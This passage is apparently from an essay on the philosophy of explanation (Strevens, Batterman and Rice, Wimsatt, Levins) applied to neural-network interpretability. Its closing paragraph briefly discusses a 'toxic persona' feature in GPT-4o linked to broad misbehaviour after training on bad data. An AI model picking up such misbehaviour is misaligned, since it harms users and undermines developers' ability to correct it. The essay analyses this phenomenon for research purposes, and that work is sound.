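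The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), offers a way to decide what an explanation can leave out. He starts with a detailed causal account that guarantees the event, then removes details or makes them less precise for as long as the rest still guarantees it. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. An explanation of why a window broke has to mention that a stone hit it hard, but not the stone's exact weight. An explanation of why it broke into these particular pieces may also need the weight and the point of impact. The standard is the same in both cases, but the more specific question makes more details relevant.

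Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), consider why very different systems behave alike. Different fluids, for example, flow in similar large-scale patterns, and a crude computer model of particles moving on a grid can reproduce them. Batterman and Rice argue that a list of features common to the fluids and the model doesn't explain the shared behavior. An explanation also has to show why their many differences don't matter. Wimsatt, in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, similarly expects large-scale regularities such as the ideal gas law to survive changes in scientists' account of the underlying processes.

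The explanation of how small networks add comes close to meeting Batterman and Rice's standard. The trigonometric identities show that the right answer gets the highest score whichever frequencies a network uses, so an explanation of why all these networks can add can correctly leave the frequencies out. To meet the same standard, researchers who list features that two language models share would also need to show that the features found in only one model make no difference to the behaviour they want to explain, which they usually haven't done.

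That condition sometimes holds even when the question is about one model. Wimsatt notes that robust behaviour at one level can make much of the detail at lower levels irrelevant. But if one model gives a dangerous answer and another gives a safe one, the features they share can't explain the difference by themselves. Something that differs between the models must contribute, such as another feature, the strength of a connection or the input a shared component receives from the rest of the network.

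Levins understood that even a good abstraction loses information. Wimsatt quotes his example of habitats that are patchy, change over time or produce little food. In Levins's models, all three conditions can have similar effects on a species because they make its environment uncertain. A single measure of uncertainty can therefore replace them, which makes general predictions much easier. But nobody can tell from that measure which condition a particular habitat has. A conservationist who wanted to help the species in one valley would need to know, because planting more food wouldn't solve a problem caused by unsteady seasons.

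The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is a similar summary, because its activity helps explain why several kinds of bad training data all produce broad misbehaviour but does not show which kind a developer used. Wimsatt warns that scientists tend to attribute too much to things they find robust, even though those things are real. To correct one misaligned model, a developer would also have to look at its other features and its training data.
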